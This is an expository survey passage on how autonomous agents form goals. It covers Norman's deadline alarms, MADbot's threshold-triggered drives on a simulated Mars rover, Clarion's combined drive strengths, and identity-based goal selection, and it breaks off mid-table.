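In the thesis, Norman dropped the initial intensity and let every alarm rise from zero. An alarm's intensity is then the goal's importance multiplied by its timeliness, a fraction between 0 and 1. An order with importance 10 and timeliness 0.3 has an intensity of 3, so it ranks below tidying a room, which has importance 5, timeliness 0.8 and an intensity of 4. The agent would think only about its most important goals, however far off they were, if importance had too much influence, and trivial but urgent goals would dominate if timeliness did.

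He also considered letting the intensity fall after P, since a late start is less likely to succeed. He kept it at the maximum because P is only an estimate, and the agent may still have time.

### What commitments do to an alarm

An agent that has already promised some of its time to other tasks needs to think about a goal earlier. Norman and Long give the example of someone about to cross a desert, who should think about water even if they have just had a drink. The agent therefore adds an allowance c for its committed time to the present time, and considers the goal when the alarm A(now + c) is at or above the threshold.

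The agent in the illustration has 10 units of commitments, so at time 25 it evaluates the alarm as if the time were 35. This raises the intensity from 0.8 to 1.2, above the trigger threshold of 1.0.

| Present time | Intensity with no commitments | Intensity with 10 units committed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 35 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

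However, the threshold also rises as the agent gets busier, so commitments that would make an alarm trigger earlier can also keep it from triggering. In this example, once the delay time has passed, 10 units of commitments add at most 0.4 to the intensity. If they raise the threshold from 1.0 to 1.2, the alarm triggers at time 25, still earlier than the 30 for an idle agent. If they raise it to 1.4, the alarm triggers at 30, the same as for an idle agent. If they raise it above 1.4, the alarm can't trigger until the threshold falls, however far ahead the agent reads it.

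A busy agent looks ahead because it may have no time for a goal later, and its threshold rises because it has little time to think about new goals now. Together, these effects tend to give the agent earlier warning of important goals and later warning, or none, of minor ones. But a minor goal may be the one that needs early warning. Norman acknowledged that a high threshold can stop the agent from considering a conflict between its current plan and a waiting goal, so that it discovers the conflict only after its own actions have made the goal impossible.

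The thesis narrows the first effect by counting only commitments that overlap the period the goal needs, from P to D. In the illustration, that period runs from 40 to 60. A commitment from 25 to 35 doesn't overlap it, so the alarm still peaks at 40. A commitment from 45 to 55 does, so the agent treats 45 as the deadline and the alarm peaks at 25.

Norman gives the example of Robby, a robot who has been made redundant. Robby has to collect his benefit by 11.30 and expects to queue for about an hour. While queuing, he remembers that he also meant to visit the job centre before noon. If the alarm had allowed for the queue, he could have gone to the job centre first. Even then, he might have planned the trip to the benefit office, and perhaps set out, before the second alarm triggered. A planner that saw both errands from the start could avoid the wasted effort, which Norman accepts as a drawback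 of hiding goals.

### How the threshold moves, and Dudley's lunch

Norman's agent adjusts the threshold to keep alarms triggering at a target rate. The target is lower when the agent has committed more of its time, especially in the near future. If alarms trigger too often, the agent raises the threshold, and if they trigger too rarely, it lowers it. Norman explains the mechanism this way, but the formal definition in the thesis has the sign reversed, so it would lower the threshold when too many alarms were triggering.

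The threshold also can't rise above a weighted average of the importance of the actions in the agent's plan, with more weight on those it will perform soon. If the agent is only tidying rooms, with importance 5, the threshold can't go above 5 however busy the agent is. An order with importance 10 will therefore get the agent's attention before the last safe moment to start, provided the agent has estimated that moment correctly.

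An example that Norman and Long adapted from the AI researcher Drew McDermott shows why alarms need a ceiling. Nell is tied to the railway tracks, a train is coming, and Dudley wants to save her. It is also lunchtime, and Dudley is hungry. In Norman and Long's version, both alarms are close to their ceilings because both goals are timely. But the ceiling for saving Nell is much higher, so a suitable threshold can let that alarm through and block the one for lunch.

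The thesis adds the reverse case, in which Dudley is already busy with lunch when he notices Nell. If the threshold depended only on how busy he was, a complicated lunch might stop him from considering the rescue. But lunch is unimportant, so the ceiling on the threshold is low and the new alarm triggers at once. The example depends on Dudley valuing the rescue more than lunch, because the alarms can't correct his values.

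Norman and Long's warehouse example follows two alarms over 50 units of time, one for preparing a customer's order and one for restocking a commodity. The order's alarm stays at zero until time 5, because the goods might perish on the loading bay if prepared too soon, and then starts to rise. The customer arrives early, at time 20. The agent treats this as a danger to the goal, so the alarm's intensity jumps above the threshold and the agent starts work on the order.

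Working on the order raises the threshold, so nothing happens when the restocking alarm reaches its maximum of 1 at about time 35. The agent finishes the order at time 38 and the threshold begins to fall. At about time 40 the order's alarm triggers again, and the agent finds that it has already met the goal and deletes the alarm. The agent doesn't turn to restocking until time 50, about 15 units after the restocking alarm peaked. That delay is harmless if the shelves still have stock, but the example doesn't include the consequences of running out.

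### Opportunities, dangers and reconsideration

The planner has no access to waiting goals, so a separate process has to detect changes that affect them. When the agent sets an alarm, it also starts a few processes that monitor for opportunities, which are actions it could take at once to achieve the goal with little further planning. Norman suggests monitoring for opportunities that are likely to arise and that the agent would be likely to take, and using more monitors for important goals.

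In Norman and Long's version, an opportunity temporarily boosts the alarm, but the thesis sets two limits. An opportunity has no effect while the alarm is at zero, so a robot that has just recharged won't stop at the next charging point it passes. An opportunity also can't raise the alarm above its normal maximum. Norman imagines Robby running from a scrap merchant, passing a charging point, and crashing into a lamp post while he considers whether to stop. The charging point makes recharging more timely but no more important, so it shouldn't distract him from escaping.

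A danger is a failed plan, an intended action that would prevent the goal, or a change that undermines an assumption behind the alarm. For example, Robby has to receive a delivery at his factory at 4 pm, and his alarm is due to peak at 3.50. He then agrees to attend a meeting across town at 2.30. He couldn't get back from there in time, so a reminder at 3.50 would be useless. In the thesis, the agent moves the alarm three and a half hours earlier, to 12.20, when Robby hasn't yet left and can still rearrange the delivery.

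Reconsidering a goal immediately is usually pointless, so after the agent considers a goal, its alarm drops and then gradually recovers. Norman and Long call this mitigation. In their 1995 version, the alarm also drops and recovers when the agent starts to pursue the goal, so it later prompts the agent to check its progress. In the thesis, the planner takes over once the agent activates a goal and the alarm is deleted, so only goals that the agent has put off keep their alarms.

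Norman has the agent reconsider these postponed goals more often as the last safe starting time approaches, and less often once it has passed. He notes that the psychologists Harris and Wilkins had found a similar increase in how often people remember things they intend to do. People also seem more likely to remember intentions that they can carry out only within a short period. Alarms don't reproduce this, but Norman did not intend them as a model of human memory.

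Each time an alarm goes off, the agent also checks whether its reasons for the goal still hold. If a customer has proved unreliable since placing an order, the agent deletes the goal. It may also give up once a deadline has passed, but only if the deadline was firm. A customer who has left won't come back for the order, but restocking may become more urgent the longer it is delayed.

### A day in the simulated warehouse

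For the thesis, Norman wrote a prototype in the programming language Miranda and followed it through 24 hours, starting at 6 am on a Monday. The agent began with 29 goals, 6 from decisions and 23 from replenishment. It was already pursuing one, tidying a storeroom, and the other 28 had alarms.

At 6 am the threshold was 5 and seven alarms triggered. The agent took up four of the goals, including orders for frozen pizza, ice cream and tortilla chips, and put off the other three. Placing an order made it easy to add other products. Five minutes later, the alarms for salsa, yoghurt and coffee had jumped from about 1.8, 4.4 and 0.9 to their maximum of 7. The agent considered all three and added yoghurt. The alarm for cat food stayed at zero because its delay time was not until midnight.

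The threshold reached 7.5 at 11 am. An alarm for tidying another room reached its maximum of 5 at 2 pm but didn't trigger until 8 pm, when the threshold had fallen back to 5. During the night the threshold fell as low as 2.5, and the agent acted on every alarm that triggered. But it couldn't use the quiet hours to check whether it had enough stock for the next day's later orders, because the alarms for those orders were still at zero. People often think ahead like this when they have little else to do.

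Norman simulated by hand the planner, the sensors and the decisions about which goals to take up, so these results show how alarms behave only when the rest of the agent is supplied. He also set the threshold at each step, so the run didn't test whether the thermostat could find suitable levels by itself. He didn't compare the agent with one that had no alarms, count missed deadlines or measure the planning time saved. His conclusion that alarms are a good initial solution therefore rests mainly on his arguments for the design.

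### Guessing how long action will take

The agent sets every alarm using L, the time it expects to need for acting. But it sets the alarm before it has planned how to pursue the goal, and the time needed depends on that plan. Norman and Long acknowledge that an agent that underestimates L may wait too long and miss the deadline.

In the earlier illustration, suppose the goal takes 30 units instead of the estimated 20. The agent has to start by time 30, but the alarm still peaks at 40. With a threshold of 1.0, it triggers at 30, just in time. With a threshold of 1.2, it triggers at 35, and the agent will be 5 units late. A low threshold can therefore get the agent started in time despite a bad estimate, so these errors do the most harm when the agent is busy and its threshold is high. Commitments that bring the alarm forward may compensate, but the agent has to guess how long those will take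 as well.

Norman and Long's first answer is to treat L as an allowance. Someone crossing London might allow an hour for the journey, or more for something important. This gives the agent a usable number, but an hour is too little if the journey takes ninety minutes.

The thesis adds a margin of error to each estimate. Suppose a customer will arrive in three hours, give or take five minutes, and preparing the order takes 20 minutes, give or take ten. The agent should start in two hours and 40 minutes, give or take 15 minutes. To be safe, it should start in two hours and 25 minutes.

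These margins reduce the risk of starting late, but they also make the agent consider goals earlier than it needs to. In the simulation, one order was due at noon and would take about two hours, and the agent had other work until ten. Starting at ten might have left just enough time, but the job could overrun by ten or twenty minutes, so Norman's program moved the alarm forward by three hours, so that it reached its maximum at nine. A plan would usually give the agent a better estimate, but the agent doesn't start planning for a goal until the alarm has triggered.

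## Drives that create a goal at a threshold

Norman's alarms count towards a deadline, which suits an order due on Friday at ten. A robot's battery has no fixed deadline, because how soon it runs out depends on what the robot does. In the mid-2000s, Alexandra Coddington and others, mostly at the University of Strathclyde, built a system called MADbot ("Motivated And Goal Directed Robot"). Most of its drives track a measured quantity, such as battery charge, and create a goal when it crosses a threshold.

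Coddington and four co-authors introduced the MADbot system in *MADbot* (2005). One of them, Derek Long, had worked on alarms with Norman. *Motivations for MADbot* (Coddington, December 2006) works through an example with a simulated Mars rover. Ground control can contact a Mars rover only at intervals, so one that has finished its instructions should be able to find useful work until the next contact.

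### Drives that choose between plans

MADbot's representation of a drive comes from earlier work with Michael Luck. Each drive, called a motivation, has the form (name, value, importance). The value is the drive's current strength, and the importance is how much the drive matters to the agent in its present situation.

Coddington and Luck (2004), in *A Motivation Based Planning and Execution Framework*, argued that a planner cut off from its surroundings loses useful information. The agent's situation could limit which goals it forms and help it rank them and choose a plan. They implemented only part of this. Their agent favoured plans whose actions would reduce its drives, but it had no working model of how goals arise or compete.

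Suppose a rover has two plans for reaching a rock, and one includes a stop to recharge. With a low battery, the rover would prefer that plan. But the drive can only affect the choice between existing plans. If neither plan included a stop, or if nobody had asked the rover to visit the rock, the low battery would have no effect. MADbot was meant to address this limitation.

### Six drives and what they watch

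The Mars rover has six drives. The thresholds below are the ones Coddington used in the example.

| Drive | What it watches | When it acts | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve energy | Battery charge, 100 units at the start | Charge falls below 40 | Goal of recharging |
| Acquire data | Time since the last panoramic image | Time exceeds 100 | Goal of taking a panorama |
| Communicate image data | Free image storage, 30 units at the start | Free storage falls below 10 | Goal of sending images to the lander |
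| Relocalise | Distance travelled since the rover last fixed its position | Distance exceeds 60 | Goal of fixing its position again |
| Safety | Whether actions succeed | An action fails | Goal of reaching a safe state |
| Replan | Length of the current action and of the remaining plan | Both are long | A search for a better plan, with no new goal |

Satisfying one drive often brings another closer to its threshold. A panorama resets the clock for acquiring data, but it uses 5 units of charge and 5 of storage. Driving uses charge, takes time and increases the uncertainty about the rover's position. The drives therefore keep producing goals for as long as the rover runs, even after it has finished everything ground control asked for.

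The drives' values are hard to compare because a pressing need gives some drives a low value and others a high one. The value for conserving energy falls as the battery runs down, while the value for acquiring data rises as time passes. An agent that always acted on the drive with the highest value would therefore make bad choices.

Importance is supposed to settle conflicts between goals. For example, if the battery is low and an interesting object is nearby, recharging should matter more than photographing the object. But Coddington gives no formula for importance, and the worked example doesn't use it. A later section covers methods for ranking competing goals.

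### From a drive to a plan and back

MADbot runs in a loop. A state estimator estimates the robot's most likely condition from its sensor readings and models of its actions' likely outcomes. The motivation component uses this estimate to update the drives and creates a goal if one has crossed its threshold. A controller passes the goal to the arbitration component, which should select the goals to pursue.

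The planner, ADAPT_LPG, then changes the current plan to include the selected goals. Another component sends the plan's actions to the robot one at a time, and a monitor checks the results and reports back to the state estimator, which starts the loop again. If an action fails, the controller can request a new plan. Goals from ground control enter through the same controller, so the planner treats them like goals from the drives.

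The designer has to decide how sensitive this loop should be. If every small change in the robot's state led to a new plan, the robot would spend its time replanning. If it responded only to large changes, it might form a goal too late.

In *Why does an Agent Act* (1995), Morignot and Hayes-Roth described an office robot at Stanford that created a goal when a need exceeded a threshold, unless a current goal would already satisfy that need. Like generactivation in Beaudoin's design, this check prevents duplicate goals. For example, a rover with a low battery that is already on its way to the charger would not create a second goal to recharge.

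The Stanford robot's need for power grew exponentially with the inverse of its battery level. Left alone for long enough, the robot went to recharge without being asked. It could also interrupt a delivery to recharge at the nearest outlet and then finish the delivery. Morignot and Hayes-Roth had not yet measured whether the robot performed better with these drives.

### A recharge goal that came one move late

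At the start of the Mars example, ground control asks for photographs of two places, objective 2 and objective 3. The rover can photograph objective 2 from waypoint 4 and objective 3 from waypoint 8. It can recharge at waypoints 1 and 5, and determine its position at waypoint 3.

The planner sends the rover from waypoint 1 to waypoint 4 through waypoints 2, 3 and 5. Adding up the published costs of each action gives the following record.

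| Action completed | Battery charge | Time since last panorama | Distance since last position fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at waypoint 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive to waypoint 4 | 62 | 76 | 38 |
| Calibrate the camera | 61 | 96 | 38 |
| Photograph objective 2 | 56 | 116 | 38 |
| Take a panorama | 51 | 0 | 38 |
| Calibrate the camera again | 50 | 20 | 38 |
| Drive to waypoint 5 | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| Drive to waypoint 3 | 30 | 60 | 58 |

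After the rover photographs objective 2, the time since the last panorama is 116, above the threshold of 100. The drive to acquire data therefore creates the goal of taking a panorama, and the planner puts it at the front of the remaining plan. The goal comes slightly late because the example updates the drives only after each action ends, but a late panorama does no harm.

The rover then sets off for objective 3. When it reaches waypoint 3, its charge is 30, below the threshold of 40, so the drive to conserve energy creates the goal of recharging. The rover has just left a charger at waypoint 5, but the drive did not act there because the charge was exactly 40 and the drive acts only below 40. The rover now has to go back to waypoint 5 and return, which uses 20 units of charge and takes 40 units of time.

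The rover nearly repeats the mistake at waypoint 3, the only place where it can fix its position. The distance since the last fix is 58, so the drive to relocalise doesn't act. The next move will take the distance past 60, but by then the rover will have left the waypoint. This matters less because the trip back from the charger to objective 3 goes through waypoint 3 anyway.

A threshold of 41 would have produced the recharge goal at the charger, but only by luck, because on another route the rover might pass a charger with 45 units left. The trigger only compares the present charge with a fixed number, without accounting for where the chargers are, how much charge the next action will use or where the plan leads. Subtracting the 10 units needed for the next move would have shown at waypoint 5 that the charge was about to fall to 30. Norman's agent looked ahead similarly by reading its alarms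 as if its committed time had already passed.

Even when a goal is created in time, the planner may put it too late in the plan. ADAPT_LPG's model of the rover doesn't include battery charge, and Coddington reports that it often put a new goal at the end of the plan. If it did so here, the rover would drive from waypoint 3 to waypoint 8, leaving 20 units of charge, and photograph objective 3, leaving 15. Returning to waypoint 5 by the same route would take 20 units, so the rover would run out of power on the way.

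### Higher thresholds and earlier opportunities

Coddington suggested making the planner achieve these goals as soon as possible and setting more cautious thresholds. A cautious threshold leaves the rover more charge for the trip to a charger but makes it stop work earlier than it usually needs to.

Operators of real rovers face a similar trade-off. According to JPL (2025), the NASA laboratory that operates the Perseverance rover on Mars, the time and energy an activity will need are hard to predict, largely because its duration and the actual temperatures are uncertain. Operators therefore tend to overestimate and add a margin, which can limit what the rover does and leave some resources unused.

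In *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, Wassel and Thomason objected to using a threshold. They imagined a robot that forms the goal of recharging only when its battery falls below 50 per cent. At 90 per cent, near a charger and with nothing else important to do, the robot has no reason to recharge under this rule, although recharging would be sensible. They proposed treating any charge below the maximum as a reason to recharge, with a priority that grows as the charge falls.

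This would have given the rover a reason to recharge at waypoint 5. The designer would still have to set the priorities that determine whether that reason was strong enough to delay the trip to objective 3. Norman's robot, by contrast, ignores charging points when it has just recharged. The two views are compatible if a nearly full battery gives only a weak reason to stop, which any real task can outweigh.

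### Putting the thresholds inside the planner

In Coddington's alternative design, the planner keeps the quantities within their limits, and the battery, panorama, storage and position drives no longer create goals. The planner's description of each action includes the action's effects on the quantities, and preconditions that rule out the action if it would take a quantity past its threshold.

For a drive between two waypoints that costs k units of charge, takes time τ and covers distance d, the preconditions are:

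- charge − k ≥ 40
- time since the last panorama + τ ≤ 100
- distance since the last position fix + d ≤ 60

These conditions would prevent both misses in the example. At waypoint 5 the rover has 40 units, and driving to waypoint 3 would leave 30, so the planner can't use that action until it has added a recharge. At waypoint 3, any further drive would take the distance past 60, so the planner has to add a position fix first. Because the planner checks every action before the rover moves, it can include these stops from the start.

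But recharging is no longer a goal the rover forms for itself, by the test in the first section. The planner adds it only because a later action requires it. If ground control withdrew its request for a photograph of objective 3, the rover would no longer have a reason to recharge. Coddington acknowledges that a rover of this design would do nothing without goals from outside. With triggers, the same rover would keep taking panoramas, sending them to the lander and recharging.

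The threshold also has a different effect as a precondition. A trigger at 40 units lets the rover use its remaining power to reach a charger, but a precondition of 40 units prevents it from ever using that power. If the rover used slightly more power than expected and had 45 units at waypoint 4, with a charger one move away, the planner could not choose that move because it would leave only 35 units. A lower limit would help, because a planner that already allows for the trip to the charger needs a reserve only for errors in its predictions.

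The preconditions can also put minor needs ahead of vital ones. In the published model, the rover can recharge only if the time since its last panorama will still be within the limit when recharging ends. A rover with a low battery may therefore have to take a panorama first.

### What happened with three planners

Coddington gave three planners the problem with all four quantities and their thresholds included. Metric-FF can't handle actions with durations, so it received an equivalent version without durations. It reported that it could find no plan. LPG-td timed out after 30 minutes without finding a plan. SGPlan found a plan that kept every quantity within its limits but included redundant actions.

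The difficulty came from including all the drives at once. Metric-FF and LPG-td found plans quickly when the planner's model included only one or two. In a later paper, *Integrating motivations with planning*, Coddington (2007) concluded from experiments with different planners that drives may bring the autonomy she wanted but also make the planning problem more complex.

SGPlan's success depended on the map. When Coddington removed the recharge point at waypoint 5, SGPlan could no longer find a plan, probably because the rover would run short of charge. A full battery gives the rover 60 units to use above its reserve of 40. Getting from waypoint 1 to waypoint 4, calibrating the camera and taking the photograph uses 44 of them. The remaining 16 aren't enough to go on to objective 3 or to return to the charger at waypoint 1, which would take 38 units by the route it came. Coddington found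 that the battery would have to hold more charge after each recharge. Similarly, a map with fewer places to determine the rover's position would need a higher limit on distance.

So a planner can fail because it missed a plan that exists or because no plan exists. Metric-FF found no plan for a problem that SGPlan solved, whereas SGPlan's failure on the smaller map probably reflects a real lack of power. An agent that rejects its own goals when planning fails has to tell these two cases apart.

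The problem matters for newer agents that combine language models with classical planners. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise agents driven by needs such as hunger because these agents only react when an internal value runs low. Their system, ValuePlanner, uses a language model to propose goals for a simulated household agent by weighing values such as achievement and environmental security. A classical planner then looks for actions that would achieve each goal. If it finds none, the system treats this as proof that the goal is unreachable and prompts the language model to diagnose the failure.

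MADbot's triggers lack this feedback, since they produce goals without any information about whether the planner can achieve them. But a failed search proves that a goal is unreachable only if the planner has ruled out every possible plan, rather than run out of time, and its model of the world is correct.

### Dividing the drives between trigger and planner

Coddington proposed a hybrid that divides the drives by how much harm neglecting each one would do. A rover with no charge is permanently stuck, and one that has lost its position can't act effectively. A rover with full storage may have to overwrite some images, but it can keep working. A late panorama does the least harm. The planner would therefore keep battery charge and position error within their limits, while triggers would create the goals of taking panoramas and sending images.

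This would leave only two quantities in the planner's model, a number that Metric-FF and LPG-td had handled. The rover would also keep working without instructions, because the panorama drive would continue to create goals and the planner would add a recharge whenever a goal required one. Coddington did not report a full run of the hybrid, so it is unclear how well the two parts would work together.

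*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes invariant goals, which are constraints an agent must maintain continuously, from transient goals, which direct it towards a particular target. An autonomous car, for example, must stay safe throughout its journey to a destination. MADbot's triggers turn a continuous need for power into a series of separate recharge goals, and nothing protects the battery between them. The hybrid would treat power as an invariant goal and panoramas as transient goals.

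Planners for real spacecraft also treat battery charge as a constraint. A planning model for Beagle 2, a British lander lost on Mars, kept the charge between a safe minimum and the battery's capacity. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) explains that the charge followed a continuous curve as the solar panels added power and the heater and instruments used it. MADbot's planner subtracts all the energy an action uses when the action ends, which works for driving but could miss a dip in the charge during a longer activity with both sun and shade.

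The onboard planner that JPL built for Perseverance went into use in October 2023 and takes minimum and maximum charge levels from the rover's operators. The battery gains charge only while the rover sleeps, so a scheduler for the mission has to create periods of sleep as well as waking and heating. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes how the scheduler leaves out an activity if including it would break a constraint. SGPlan could not leave out a photograph when the charger disappeared, because it had to achieve both or fail. But people still choose Perseverance's activities, and the scheduler adds sleep periods to support them, much as MADbot's planner adds recharges.

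### What MADbot left unbuilt

MADbot's thresholds were fixed. Coddington suggested adjusting them according to the number of goals the agent was pursuing and the length of its plan, so that an idle rover would form more goals and a busy one fewer. These adjustable thresholds would determine whether a goal formed, unlike Norman's moving threshold, which determined which existing goals got attention.

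An idle rover would have to lower the thresholds of some drives and raise those of others. Lowering the panorama threshold from 100 to 60 would make it take pictures more often, but lowering the battery threshold would make it recharge later. To recharge during quiet periods, it would have to raise the battery threshold. If it raised that threshold above 90 when it had nothing to do, it would also recharge in Wassel and Thomason's example.

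Each drive could also produce only one fixed goal. Coddington wanted drives that could offer alternative goals, such as storing a new image on any of several devices. The agent would then need a way to choose between them, because they might satisfy the drive equally well but use very different amounts of resources.

The arbitration component was meant to make that choice, but Coddington also left it for further work, so MADbot had no working method for choosing. The rover in the Mars example would soon need one. If it goes back from waypoint 3 to recharge, it will have travelled 68 units since its last position fix when it reaches waypoint 5, so a second drive will create a goal before the rover has achieved the first goal. Here the rover can recharge and then fix its position on the way to objective 3. With less power or time, it might have to give up one of its goals.

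## Several drives acting together on one choice of goal

MADbot's drives each created a separate goal. Other designers combined the drives before setting a goal, so their systems can choose a goal that helps with several needs over one that serves only the strongest need.

Clarion, which Ron Sun and colleagues developed at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, works this way. It is a cognitive architecture, a general computer model of how the parts of a mind work together.

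### Drives and goals in Clarion

In *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* (2009), Sun separated implicit drives from explicit goals. The agent can't readily inspect the process that produces a drive such as hunger. It forms a goal, which is specific and open to reasoning, as it deals with a particular situation. Many drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues one goal at a time.

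Clarion is only partly symbolic. Its goals and rules are explicit symbols, while neural networks do much of the implicit processing.

In *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, Wilson, Helie and Sun divide the built-in drives into two groups. The low-level drives are mostly bodily, such as food, water, sleep and avoiding danger. The high-level drives are mostly social and include belonging, power, achievement, fairness, honour and curiosity. An agent can also acquire drives through conditioning or receive them as instructions. By the test in the first section, a goal that arises from an instructed drive is still the agent's own, even though somebody else supplied the drive.

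### From drive strengths to a goal

Gomez and Sun (2024), in *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control*, calculate the strength of a drive d as:

ds(d) = stimulus(d) × deficit(d)

The deficit is the agent's internal tendency towards the drive, which may reflect a bodily shortage or a lasting sensitivity. The stimulus is how relevant the present situation is to the drive. Multiplying the two has a precedent in psychology. According to *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, a 2018 review, Toates described motivation as the product of an internal state, such as thirst, and an incentive, such as available water.

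The stimulus lets the agent respond to opportunities. MADbot's rover left a charger with 40 units of power in its battery because its rule compared only its charge with a threshold. In a design like Clarion's, a nearby charger could raise the stimulus and strengthen the drive to recharge before the battery was low.

But simple multiplication has an awkward result. If there is no food in sight, the stimulus may be zero, and then a starving agent has no hunger drive and no reason to search. The sample formula that Wilson and colleagues give for food avoids this by setting a minimum:

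ds(food) = 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit)

The factor 0.95 is the drive's gain, which can differ between individuals. Some social drives also have a baseline. The drive for belonging, for example, is 0.50 × deficit × stimulus + 0.20, so it never falls to zero.

Clarion then calculates the strength of each candidate goal g by adding up the support from all the drives:

gs(g) = Σ relevance(d, g) × ds(d)

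The relevance is how well the goal would serve the drive in the current situation. The agent chooses a goal at random, with stronger goals more likely to be chosen. The probability of choosing g is e^(gs(g)/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the candidates. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the agent nearly always chooses the strongest goal.

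Suppose a simulated animal is hungry and has noticed signs of a predator. It can forage in an open meadow or eat the smaller supply of food in its burrow. Its food deficit is 0.8 and the food stimulus is 0.75, so its food drive has a strength of 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The sample formula for the drive to avoid danger is 0.98 × stimulus × certainty, which gives 0.49 for a stimulus of 0.5 and a certainty of 1. These inputs and the relevance values below are illustrative.

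| | Drive strength | Relevance to foraging in the meadow | Relevance to eating in the burrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.57 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Avoiding danger | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Total goal strength** | | **0.56** | **0.79** |

At a temperature of 0.2, the animal has about a 76 per cent chance of choosing the burrow. Wilson and colleagues also describe a winner-take-all rule, in which the agent picks the goal that best serves its strongest drive. Under that rule, the animal would go to the meadow, because food is the stronger drive and the meadow has more of it. They prefer the combined score, which lets the agent find a compromise.

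They also add a bonus to the current goal so that the agent doesn't keep switching. If the danger stimulus fell to 0.1 while the animal was eating in the burrow, the meadow would score 0.52 and the burrow 0.48. A bonus of 0.1 would keep the animal in the burrow until the meadow's lead exceeded 0.1.

Adding the drives together assumes that they can all be measured on one scale, and Beaudoin and Sloman denied that this is always possible. It also lets several weak drives outweigh a vital one. For example, three social drives with a strength of 0.3 each would give a party a total of 0.9, while a food drive of 0.8 would give a meal only 0.8, if each goal fully served its own drives and did nothing for the others.

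The formula also needs candidate goals to score. Wilson and colleagues suggest basing relevance on how well a goal has addressed a drive in the past, which would let the agent learn that the meadow is usually empty. A goal the agent has never tried has no history, so the designer must supply its relevance or the agent must estimate it another way.

### What Clarion's match with human data can show

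Sun's group tests Clarion mainly by comparing it with people. For example, Gomez and Sun simulated a 2007 experiment by Schmeichel with 141 participants. One group had to ignore distracting words while watching a video, and the other did not. Both then took memory tests. The first group scored lower on average, 32.9 against 34.7 on one test and 34.9 against 38.3 on the other, although Gomez and Sun say the differences were not statistically significant.

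In their explanation, self-control partly satisfies the drive for achievement, which then weakens and leaves less reason for effortful thinking. In the simulation, the drive weakened at a rate of 0.54 for the group that ignored the words and 0.36 for the other group. The first group then relied more on automatic processing and did worse on the memory task.

Gomez and Sun report that the exact parameter values weren't important. But they chose a faster decline for the group that was supposed to tire more, so the simulation shows that the mechanism can produce the effect but gives little evidence that it does so in people. It also provides little information about how drives jointly determine goals, because every simulated participant had the same goal, to take part in the experiment, and only the achievement drive affected the result.

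### A robot that can change its own priorities

The Stanford office robot, which Morignot and Hayes-Roth presented at a 1995 symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, also combined its motivations in a weighted sum. They adapted five motivations from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs:

- **Physiological:** keeping the battery charged
- **Safety:** staying away from stairs and from agents that might attack it
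- **Affiliation:** helping other agents with what they want done
- **Achievement:** finishing its own jobs
- **Learning:** visiting places it doesn't know yet

Each of the robot's five motivations had a weight and a need that depended on the robot's state. The list of weights was the robot's motivational profile. To decide what to do next, the robot rated each reasoning step it could take, such as making a plan for a goal. For each motivation, it multiplied the weight, the current need and the relevance of the step's goal, and then added the five results. The weight functions much like the gain in Clarion.

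The robot could not control its needs, but the designer could preset the weights of those needs and the robot could change them. In Morignot and Hayes-Roth's examples, a "starving artist" gives learning more weight than physiological needs, and a tank on a battlefield gives achievement more weight than safety. A robot in a building with few electrical outlets could increase the weight of its physiological needs, so that it planned to use every outlet on its way. They compare this to a driver who joins a long highway with few rest areas and decides to stop at more of them.

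With a weighted sum, the robot could run out of battery if its other motivations were strong enough. The threshold described in the previous section provides some protection, because a pressing need can still create a goal by itself.

The published results are brief. The robot recharged unprompted, as described in the previous section, and combined two requests into a longer plan. These runs show that needs, as well as requests from people, could create goals. They don't compare different profiles or show that the robot improved its performance by changing its own profile. The safety need was constant in the implementation, so approaching danger could not make it stronger.

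Morignot and Hayes-Roth recognised that a robot following its own motivations always does the right thing by its own standards. To evaluate a profile, they therefore planned to define performance criteria that depended only on the environment.

### Identity as a source of goals

Weights for battery level or danger give an agent little guidance about what kind of work to look for when its usual work disappears. Addison (2022), in *The Source of Desire*, proposed guiding this choice with an "identity profile" containing the agent's roles, values, beliefs and attitudes. The profile would supply the pool of goals the agent could pursue.

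Each role is a small network of related words. The role "barista", for example, connects to "server", and a database of common-sense knowledge could suggest actions and goals associated with serving. Beliefs could change the agent's priorities. A barista who wants tips and believes that customers are talkative and easygoing might chat with them before finishing their orders.

The profile also includes personality traits, which affect how the agent pursues a goal. In Addison's example, a conscientiousness score of 0.1 gives a score of 0.083 for being organised. This counts as weak, so the agent behaves carelessly, in keeping with its identity, and serves a customer the wrong item.

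The 2022 paper described a design but reported no experiment. By 2024, Addison had implemented a version in la VIDA, the system behind Alfred, the household robot stranded on an island. Addison gives Alfred the roles of functional robot and housekeeper, and a handwritten table maps these roles to drives. The housekeeper role, for example, gives Alfred the drive to maintain order. Alfred's profile also has scores for five personality factors and ten values, with achievement at the maximum of 1 and pleasure at the minimum of −1.

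When Alfred has fewer than two adopted goals, the system looks for another in its library. It removes goals whose preconditions don't hold, such as cooking when there is no food, and ranks the rest partly by "self-concordance", or how well each goal fits the profile. After each attempt, Alfred records whether it succeeded and how much effort and frustration it involved, and this record affects later rankings. If two drives conflict, the stronger one dominates, which is closer to Clarion's winner-take-all rule than to its combined score.

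### The castaway experiment

Addison tested the motivation system with an ablation, comparing an agent that had the system with a baseline agent that didn't. The baseline agent worked in the family home, while the motivated agent chose its goals on the island. Each pursued up to seven goals in a session, and Addison ran 100 sessions. After each goal, Addison measured the total utility of the goals achieved so far, averaged over the sessions. Each goal had a utility from 0 to 20, meant to represent its benefit to the agent and its surroundings.

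The motivated agent did better overall. Addison shows the size of the difference only in a graph and calls the results encouraging but "far from conclusive".

The two agents also had different goals to choose from.

| Goal | Utility | Available at home | Available on the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean an area | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Maintain itself | 13 | Yes | Yes |
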